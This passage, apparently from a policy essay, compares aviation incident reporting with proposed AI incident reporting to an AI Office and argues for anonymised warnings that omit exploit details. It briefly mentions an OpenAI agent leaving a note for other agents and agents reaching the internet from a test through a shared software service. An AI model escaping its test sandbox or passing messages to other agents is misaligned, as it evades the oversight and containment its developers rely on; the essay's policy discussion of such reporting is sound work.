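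Warning signs are also much better defined in aviation than in AI. Rules set the minimum distance between aircraft, so a controller knows when to report. No equivalent rule covered the first note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May 2026. It would be unfair to fine an engineer for failing to recognise a danger that experts have not yet defined. A voluntary channel for reporting anything that looks hazardous would suit AI developers better at first, and the AI Office could make it compulsory to report particular events as their importance becomes clear.

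Finally, a published AI incident report may help attackers. A report about a misunderstood radio message would be of little use to a saboteur, but a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test could serve as instructions. Even in aviation, the Regulation denies outsiders direct access to the central database for security reasons, though it allows authorities to publish anonymised reports. The AI Office could similarly send other developers a short warning once the first company has fixed the vulnerability. It could say, for example, that agents had used a shared software service to reach the internet, without describing the exploit. A testing team could then check its own simulation for the same weakness that day.
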